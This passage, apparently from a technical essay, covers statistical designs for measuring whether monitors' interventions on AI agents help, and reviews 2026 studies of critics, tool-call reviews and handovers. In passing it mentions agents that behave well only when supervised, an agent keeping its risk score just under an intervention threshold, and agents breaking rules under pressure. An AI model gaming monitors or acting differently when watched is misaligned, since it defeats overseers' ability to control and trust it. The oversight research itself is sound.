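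Suppose the operator knows from long experience that the agent fails at 30% of the risky points with an intervention, and wants to know whether it fails more often without one. The program withholds 10% of the interventions, so $w_tY_t$ is 10 if the agent fails after a withheld intervention and 0 otherwise. With $\nu = 0.3$ and a stake of 0.1, each such failure multiplies the money by 1.97 and every other point multiplies it by 0.97. Since the true rate without an intervention is 60%, the money grows by about 1.2% per point and reaches 20 units after a little under 300 points on average. By then, the program has withheld fewer than 30 interventions and caused about eight extra failures, compared with 30 if the experiment had run for all 1,000 points.

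The experimenter learns less by stopping this early. The lower limit has only just passed 30%, so the data show that intervening helps but not by how much. The simple estimate also tends to exaggerate the effect then, because a run of failures often triggers the stop. Confidence sequences are also usually wider than ordinary intervals, as Hadad and colleagues found in simulations, though *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) reports that its own were not much wider.

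The method of Waudby-Smith and colleagues requires outcomes within known limits and a known, non-zero probability for every choice the target policy might make, but no limit on the largest weight. Their example is a trial that assigns a new treatment with probability 1/5 to most people but 1/1000 to a small high-risk group. The width of the interval depends on how much the weighted outcomes actually vary, so a possible weight of 1,000 doesn't make it uselessly wide.

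The method also assumes that earlier assignments don't affect later situations or outcomes. If there is such carryover, the sequence is still valid for an average that depends on the assignments so far, but not for what would have happened if another intervention policy had been used from the start. Treating each episode of a fully trained agent as one observation avoids the problem.

### When no intervention can be withheld

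Some failures are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database. If the program always intervenes where such a failure is possible, positivity fails at those points. Suppose it always intervenes at the 200 risky points of the original example and tosses a fair coin at the 800 safe ones. The weighted estimate for never intervening then averages 4% instead of 16%, because it includes no failures from the risky points.

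The operator can still randomise between two protective interventions, such as blocking an action and asking a human to approve it. This shows which works better but not how much harm either prevents. Four other designs give partial information about the effect of intervening at all.

The experimenter can run the agent in a **contained test environment**, a copy of its surroundings where its actions have no real consequences, and withhold half of the interventions there. This is the only one of the four designs that shows what the agent does at the most dangerous points without an intervention. It can't estimate the effect in real use unless the test situations resemble real ones and the agent behaves the same in both. Some of Langlois and Everitt's agents behaved well only in the simulation where a supervisor checked them, which shows that training can produce agents that behave differently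 in the two settings. If the containment fails, the test may cause the harm it was meant to avoid.

**Randomising near a risk threshold.** Suppose a risk score equals the agent's chance of failure without an intervention, and an intervention halves that chance. The program always intervenes above a score of 0.6, never below 0.4, and intervenes at random half the time in between. If scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the experiment correctly estimates an average effect of −25 percentage points in that range. It can't estimate the −45 point effect at 0.9 without assuming that the pattern continues. This design only makes sense if failures at moderate scores are recoverable and the score separates them from irreversible ones.

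**Regression discontinuity** needs no random draw. If the program already intervenes at every score above 0.5 and at none below, an analyst can compare points just above the threshold with points just below it. Comparing all the points on each side would wrongly suggest that intervening does harm, because with evenly spread scores the agent fails at 37.5% of the points above the threshold and 25% of those below. Within 0.1 of the threshold, the rates are 27.5% and 45%, a difference of −17.5 percentage points. This still understates the effect, because the points above remain riskier than those below. Fitting a straight line to the outcomes on each side and comparing the lines at 0.5 gives the correct effect there, −25 percentage points.

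This comparison assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold and that the agent can't control which side it lands on. An agent that has learned to keep its score just under 0.5 would invalidate the comparison. Even if the assumptions hold, the method estimates the effect only at the threshold. With the same points between 0.4 and 0.6, its standard error is also about twice that of the coin toss, because estimating the end of a line is harder than estimating an average. An operator who can accept some random assignments near the threshold should therefore usually prefer them.

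**Bounds.** The analyst can instead calculate the best and worst cases. In the example with 200 risky points, never intervening would lead to between 0 and 200 failures at those points, plus 40 at the safe points, so the failure rate would be between 4% and 24%. Always intervening leads to a 14% failure rate, so it changes the rate by between −10 and +10 percentage points compared with never intervening. These bounds need no assumption about how the agent would behave at the risky points, but they don't show whether intervening helps.

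Plausible assumptions can narrow the bounds. Suppose a separate experiment at slightly less dangerous points shows that the agent fails half the time without an intervention. If failures are at least as common at the risky points, never intervening fails at least 14% of the time, and the effect is between −10 and 0 percentage points. The operator then knows that always intervening does no harm on average, but still can't give a single estimate of the benefit.

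These designs are more informative together. An experimenter can measure the effect at moderate risk both in the test environment and in real use, where a coin toss decides whether to intervene. If the two estimates differ, the test environment is also a poor guide to the effect at higher risk. If they agree, there is some reason to trust the test results at higher risk, although an agent might still behave differently when the stakes are higher.

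## Randomised interventions on language-model agents, 2026

A program can pause a language-model agent before each action, and most tests of such agents run in simulated environments, where withholding an intervention harms nobody. Several studies in 2026 used these conditions to measure whether intervening improves an agent's results. They found that intervening can help, have no effect or ruin the agent's performance, and that the monitor's accuracy poorly predicts which will happen.

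### An accurate critic that did harm

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model, the critic, to predict at each step of an agent's work whether the task would fail. On tasks not in its training data, the critic's AUROC was 0.94, meaning it ranked a failing case above a successful one 94% of the time. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the program either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (a rollback) or let the action stand and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task.

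On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, rollbacks reduced the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. With the same critic and rule, an agent based on GLM-4.7 succeeded 70.3% of the time, the same as without the critic. The MiniMax agent often got stuck in a loop of rollbacks and ran out of steps. With the intervention, it gave no answer to 46% of the questions, compared with 3% without it.

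The critic's timing made little difference. For a third agent, based on Qwen-3-8B, success fell from 57% to 51% when the critic timed the rollbacks and to 49% when equally frequent rollbacks occurred at random steps. The random rollbacks were randomised control actions, although Vasudev and colleagues used them only as a baseline for the critic. With every random draw logged, researchers could also use the same runs to estimate at which steps a rollback does the most harm.

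### Recoveries, disruptions and chance

To explain these results, Vasudev and colleagues compared runs of the same task with and without the critic. They call a task a recovery if it fails without the critic and succeeds with it, and a disruption if the reverse happens. Let $p$ be the failure rate without the critic, $r$ the share of those failures that become recoveries, and $d$ the share of the successes that become disruptions. The critic then changes the success rate by

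$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d.$$

This is positive when $p(r+d) > d$, so intervention helps if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

A pilot tested the rule with the Qwen agent on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent failed 89% of the time, with $r = 12\%$ and $d = 56\%$. This failure rate is above the threshold of $0.56/(0.12+0.56) = 82\%$, so the rule predicts a gain of $0.89\times12 - 0.11\times56 = 4.5$ percentage points. In the full test on 202 tasks, the best of four versions of the intervention raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. The p-value was 0.014, but a simple correction for having tried four versions would raise it to 0.056.

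The pilot is weak evidence. Its percentages are consistent with 150 pairs of runs (three per task), with 16 recoveries among 134 failures and 9 disruptions among 16 successes. If the critic had no effect and the pairs were independent, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur about 23% of the time.

The rates $r$ and $d$ also include changes due to chance. A language-model agent usually picks its words at random, so two runs of one task can end differently without any intervention. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time on every task and the intervention does nothing. In paired runs, 60% of the failures would then "recover" and 40% of the successes would be "disrupted", entirely by chance. The threshold would be $0.4/(0.6+0.4) = 40\%$, the same as the failure rate, so the rule would still correctly predict no change. Chance doesn't bias the difference in success rates, because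 chance recoveries and chance disruptions are equally common on average and cancel out.

Chance probably accounts for many of the recoveries and disruptions in the study. For the Qwen agent on HotPotQA, picking the better of two ordinary runs would raise success from 57% to 68%, so two ordinary runs have different outcomes on about 22% of the questions. In one batch of 100 questions, the runs with and without the critic had different outcomes on 18, with 11 disruptions and 7 recoveries. The critic may therefore have caused few of these changes, unless the shared random seed kept each pair of runs identical until the critic intervened.

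On the tasks used to estimate $r$ and $d$, the rule only checks whether recoveries outnumber disruptions, that is, whether success went up. Measuring the two rates separately would be useful if they stayed the same on easier or harder tasks, but rates that arise from chance don't. If the agent in the example failed 70% of the time on harder tasks, using the old rates would give a predicted gain of $0.7\times60 - 0.3\times40 = 30$ points from an intervention that does nothing. The rule fails in a similar way on the study's pooled counts for GLM-4.7, which imply a threshold of 37%. This agent failed on 66% of the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, so under the rule intervention should have raised its success by about 11 points. All four versions of the intervention lowered it, by 3 to 11 points, although GAIA had only 30 tasks.

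Vasudev and colleagues' advice to run a pilot before deploying a critic is still sensible, but the operator should mainly look at the net difference. If 22% of pairs differ by chance, a pilot with one pair for each of 50 tasks has a standard error of 6.6 points. Such a pilot would reveal a 26-point collapse but could easily miss a 3-point gain.

### One draw per session

Arena, a platform that ranks AI models by how they perform for its users, launched a randomised comparison of agents called Agent Arena in June 2026. It treats an agent as a set of components, such as the main model, the tools and the instructions, and draws each at random at the start of a session, but the June version randomised only the main model. In one week the comparison covered about 128,000 sessions, in which people used agents for programming, research and other work.

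If $T_i$ is the model drawn for session $i$ and $Y_i$ is the outcome, the estimated effect of model $t$ is

$$\hat\tau(t) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} w_iY_i}{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} w_i} - \frac{\sum_i w_iY_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{q(T_i)}{p_i(T_i)}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability with which Arena drew the model, and $q$ is its probability under a baseline that usually gives every model the same chance. This is Hájek's estimator, used to compare one model with the average of the pool. Suppose Arena draws three models with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they succeed in 60%, 50% and 40% of sessions. The plain average over sessions is 53%, so the first model would seem to add 7 points. The weighted average is 50%, so the first model's effect is +10 points. Adding a fourth model that succeeds in 70% of sessions would lower this effect to +5 points, even though the first model had not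 changed.

Arena calculates the effect on each of several outcomes separately and averages the results. Random assignment doesn't protect all of these outcomes equally from bias. One outcome is the number of commands an agent needs to recover after a command fails. If sessions without a failed command are excluded, which sessions count depends on the model. Suppose two models both fail on the same 10 hard commands and need four attempts to recover from each, but one also fails on 30 easy commands and recovers from each of those in one attempt. That model would average 1.75 attempts and the other 4, so the model that fails more often would look better at recovering. Arena announced new outcomes and revised definitions in November 2026.

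An operator could use session-level draws for oversight by randomly assigning a complete intervention policy to each episode. Comparing the policies would then require no model of the effects and no product of weights, however many decisions an episode contained. But the operator could evaluate only the policies included in the draw, and couldn't tell which interventions made the difference. Agent Arena's users also intervene, and Arena found that after an agent's first response, they take back control far more often than they hand over more of it. Nobody randomises these corrections, so the session-level draws can't show whether they help.

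### A draw at every tool call

Sawarni and colleagues randomised individual interventions. Whenever an agent proposed a tool call, such as a request to look up or cancel an order, their program sent the proposal for review with probability 1/2 before carrying it out.

The main experiment used τ-bench Retail, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers under a store's rules. The agents were based on two small models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. The reviewer was GPT-6 Luna, set to reason at length. It received the rules, the conversation and the proposal, but couldn't query the store's database. Each agent completed 2,280 trajectories, ten for each of 228 tasks, and the outcome was whether the task succeeded.

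When the reviewer approved a proposal, the call went ahead as it would have without a review, so the effect of review comes from the proposals the reviewer changed. If a reviewer changed one proposal in ten and each change raised the chance of success by 30 percentage points, the measured effect of a review would be 3 percentage points.

Sawarni and colleagues estimated three effects, which can differ considerably. Suppose an agent proposes to cancel an order in each of 1,000 conversations. If the program sends this proposal for review, the agent never proposes another cancellation, and 90% of the tasks succeed. If the program doesn't send it, the agent always proposes a second cancellation, and the task succeeds 80% of the time when the second proposal is reviewed and 60% of the time when it isn't. If a coin toss decides whether each proposal is reviewed, the log will contain 1,000 first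 proposals and about 500 second ones.

| Effect on success (points) | First proposal | Second proposal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review, later reviews random | 90 − 70 = 20 | 80 − 60 = 20 | 20.0 |
| One review, no later reviews | 90 − 60 = 30 | 80 − 60 = 20 | 26.7 |
| Review every cancellation instead of none | – | – | 90 − 60 = 30 |

**The blip with randomised continuation** is the effect of one review if a coin toss keeps deciding on later reviews. It is closely related to the excursion effects in micro-randomised trials, and the researchers estimated it with augmented weighting. For a group $G$ of proposals, such as all proposed cancellations, they average the scores $D$ from that estimator:

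$$\hat\tau(G) = \frac{1}{N(G)}\sum_i\sum_t \mathbf 1\{H_{it}\in G\}\,D_{it},$$

where $N(G)$ is the number of proposals in the group. A conversation with five matching proposals therefore counts five times as much as a conversation with one. All five scores depend on the same final outcome, so the researchers calculate the standard error from the variation between conversations.

**The blip with no later review** is the effect of one review if the program skips all reviews after it. In most logged conversations some later reviews took place, so the researchers use g-estimation to subtract their effects. In τ-bench Retail, the model of these effects has 24 inputs, including the proposed tool, whether an earlier call returned an error and whether an earlier review changed a proposal. Its coefficients differ between four phases of a conversation, such as before the agent has identified the customer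 and after it has changed something in the database. Earlier reviews remain random, so the average still covers situations that arose in partly reviewed conversations.

**The policy gain** compares reviewing every proposal in a group, and nothing else, with never reviewing. The researchers again use the estimated blip effects to correct the average outcome in the log. In the example, 80% of the logged tasks succeed. For never reviewing, the calculation removes the reviews of half the first proposals and of 250 second proposals:

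$$80 - 0.5\times30 - 0.25\times20 = 60\%.$$

For reviewing every cancellation, it adds the missing ones:

$$80 + 0.5\times10 + 0.25\times20 = 90\%.$$

A review of the first proposal is worth 30 points if no review follows, but only 10 if the second proposal will get a review anyway. The researchers therefore fit a separate model for each policy.

This difference matters when an operator decides whether to intervene now or wait. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of agents that offer help without being asked, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out that staying silent has an option value because the system can still act later. The blip that assumes no later review removes that option. An operator who will review later proposals should use an estimate that includes those reviews.

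### Results in customer service

For the GPT-5 nano agent, review had a positive estimated effect both for calls that read the database and for calls that change it. The individual intervals for cancelling an order and changing its items were above zero, but the one for changing the payment method included zero. For the Claude Haiku agent, review had almost no effect when averaged across all reading calls, but it had a positive effect for calls that fetch account details.

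The researchers then checked the model-based policy gains for GPT-5 nano by running nine policies directly, each in 456 new episodes. Each policy reviews one family of calls. For all nine, the direct estimate and the estimate from the randomised data were both positive, and their intervals overlapped. For eight, the direct estimate also fell inside the model-based interval.

This is useful evidence, because the estimate for never reviewing depends heavily on the model. But the check could miss a moderate error. If about half of the tasks succeed and the comparison run without reviews also has 456 episodes, each direct gain has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. If the two estimates are equally precise and the model is exactly right, the direct estimate should fall inside the model's interval about 83% of the time, or for about 7.5 of the nine policies. If the model is off by one standard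 error, the expected number is still about 6.6. The nine comparisons also share the same randomised data, and the direct gains share the same baseline, so a baseline that was low by chance would have raised all nine gains.

Reusing one experiment to compare many policies saves a lot of computation. Running nine policies directly took 4,104 episodes, not counting the baseline, while the 2,280 randomised trajectories can give an estimate for any number of policies. The direct runs covered policies that review only one kind of call, so the agreement doesn't show that the model would be equally accurate for a policy that reviews everything.

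### Results on a simulated phone

The second experiment used ToolSandbox, in which an agent completes tasks on a simulated phone by changing settings, sending messages, setting reminders and so on. Each agent completed 3,096 trajectories. The outcome was the benchmark's partial-credit score for how closely the agent's work met the task's requirements.

Sawarni and colleagues reported effects for 49 overlapping groups of proposals, from broad capabilities to single tools. With later reviews assigned at random, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls for time and calculations raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that capability, reviewing calls that construct a timestamp from a date and time raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). A kind of call may therefore be worth reviewing even if the average for its broader capability does not show it.

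The timestamp result is one of 49 estimates of the same kind of effect, and the researchers did not correct the intervals for the number of comparisons. If review had no effect on any group, about two or three of the 49 intervals would be expected to exclude zero. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by 49, which widens the timestamp interval to about −2.7 to 16.5. This correction is stricter than necessary for overlapping groups, but an effect that stands out among many noisy ones tends to be smaller when measured again. The researchers recommend testing such candidates in new trials with the comparisons fixed in advance, and the timestamp call is a good first candidate.

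The size of the benefit also depends on what the reviewer knows. In some versions of the tasks, the researchers scrambled the names or descriptions of the agent's tools but gave the reviewer the relevant rules. Part of the effect in those versions may come from this extra information, which an operator's reviewer might not have.

Sawarni and colleagues also used the design with coding tasks from ImpossibleBench to find when outside pressure is most likely to make an agent break its rules. The estimated effect was larger when the agent had fewer attempts left.

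### How far the estimates carry over

The agents in these experiments were small models at low or minimal reasoning settings, while the reviewer could reason at length. Some of the benefit of a review may come from having a more capable system take one of the agent's steps. A stronger agent might make fewer mistakes that a reviewer can catch, or different ones. Sawarni and colleagues note that the most capable models may already have saturated these benchmarks, so an experiment with such models would need harder tasks.

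Another weakness is that the researchers chose the inputs to the blip models by hand. They also chose the form of the ToolSandbox model after looking at diagnostics, and the intervals don't include the uncertainty from that choice. For reviews with randomised continuation, the model and the weighting estimator gave almost identical results. This is only limited evidence that the model is correct, because with a constant assignment probability and a separate coefficient for each tool, a linear model gets the average for a tool about right even if it is wrong about which situations make review useful. That error matters much more when the analyst uses the model to remove the effects of later reviews.

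The confidence intervals treat all trajectories as independent, although the 2,280 runs of each agent come from 228 tasks, half of which are variants of the others. This assumption matters little for the average effect on these tasks, because the program made a new random draw at each proposal in every run. But ten runs of one task provide less information about new tasks than one run each of ten tasks.

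Confidence intervals that treat runs as independent are too narrow for new tasks when the effect varies between tasks, and the error grows with that variation. In a simple case with one proposal per trajectory, a success rate near 50% and an accurate outcome model, the interval should be about 16% wider if the effect has a standard deviation of 20 points between tasks, and about 50% wider if it is 40 points. The problem could be larger in ToolSandbox, where each of the 129 basic scenarios appears in 24 trajectories. Calculating standard errors from the variation between tasks would fix it.

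### Rerunning an agent from a saved state

Some researchers rerun an agent from a saved state, once for each option, instead of drawing one option at random. This method, called counterfactual replay, is Holland's first solution to the problem that a single run shows the outcome of only one option.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used replay to study why accurate failure predictions lead to poor interventions. At saved points in ALFWorld tasks, they tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert program, and quitting. They kept a replay only if it matched the original run step by step up to the saved point. They scored success as 1, failure as −1 and quitting as 0, with small deductions for steps and for calling the expert.

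At points where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was the best choice 46% of the time and quitting 48%. Points where handing over was best had similar risk scores to points where quitting was best, so no threshold on the score could separate them. Recalibrating one confidence score reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve decisions based on it, because the scores stayed in the same order.

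Training the predictor on the results of intervening did help. Zhang and colleagues kept the inputs, model type and decision rule the same and changed only what the model learned to predict. Regret, the average shortfall from the best of the three options, was 0.51 when the model predicted failure and 0.09 when it predicted the value of handing over. Vasudev and colleagues' critic also learned to predict failure, which helps explain how interventions based on it could be harmful despite its AUROC of 0.94.

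Zhang and colleagues then tested their approach without replay on 300 new tasks, with the model GPT-5.4 in place of the perfect expert:

| Rule for handing over | Tasks handed over | Success |
|---|---|---|
| When predicted failure is high | 48% | 37% |
| Trained on the results of intervening | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

The rule trained on interventions did better in all six groups of 50 tasks. However, it scored only 0.03 higher than quitting every task immediately, because each failure lowered the score as much as each success raised it. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better handovers and how much from quitting at better moments. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was having the same model check its own answer, regret fell by only 0.02 to 0.03.

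### Replay or random assignment

Replay gives a result for both options at every point, but when the agent's behaviour is random, some apparent rescues still happen by chance, as in the paired runs of Vasudev and colleagues. Replay may therefore be little more precise than choosing one option at each point by coin toss.

In the running example with 200 risky and 800 safe decision points, replaying both options once at each point takes 2,000 runs and gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Choosing one option by coin toss at each of 2,000 separate points gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Replay does better here only because it compares the options at equally risky points. When Zhang and colleagues ran both options five times at a sample of points, the best choice changed at 4% of the points in ALFWorld and 8% in a second environment, ScienceWorld, so a single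 run of each option was usually enough in those environments.

Replay has a greater advantage when later decisions matter. After the chosen point, the program can run both versions with no further intervention or under any other intervention policy, so it measures the effect under that continuation directly. Sawarni and colleagues instead need a model to adjust for later reviews assigned by coin toss.

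Replay requires restoring an earlier state, which is rarely possible with live customers or outside services. The design used by Sawarni and colleagues randomises without a saved state, so it could work in real use if withholding a review is acceptable. An operator could use replay in testing to find promising interventions, then randomise the best few in real use.

Replay is also increasingly used to diagnose failures. Sawarni and colleagues cite several studies from 2026 that rerun agents from chosen points to find the step that caused a failure or to test a repair. Zhang and colleagues describe work in which a monitor predicts that a software agent will fail and restarts it. In that work, the value of an alarm also depends on what happens after it. Tang and colleagues conclude from a wider literature that accurate offline classification doesn't predict whether interventions help in use,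 and they call for counterfactual evidence.

### What fixed agents leave out

In the experiments on critics, reviews and handovers, the agent's model did not change during the test, and each episode started fresh. Sawarni and colleagues' estimates therefore include how an agent reacts to earlier corrections in the same conversation, but not what it would learn if its developer trained it further on the reviewed conversations.

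After such training, the agent might stop making the mistakes that the reviewer corrects, so review would become less useful. It might instead come to rely on the reviewer and propose calls more carelessly, which would make review look more useful while the agent got worse. Measuring these changes requires separate training runs.

Operators often replace models, rewrite instructions and add tools, and any of these changes can affect what the agent proposes and how it responds to a correction. The same rollback rule left GLM-4.7's success rate unchanged and cut MiniMax's by 26 points, so an estimate for one model is weak evidence about its replacement. Operators who keep randomising a small share of reviews can measure the effect again after each change.
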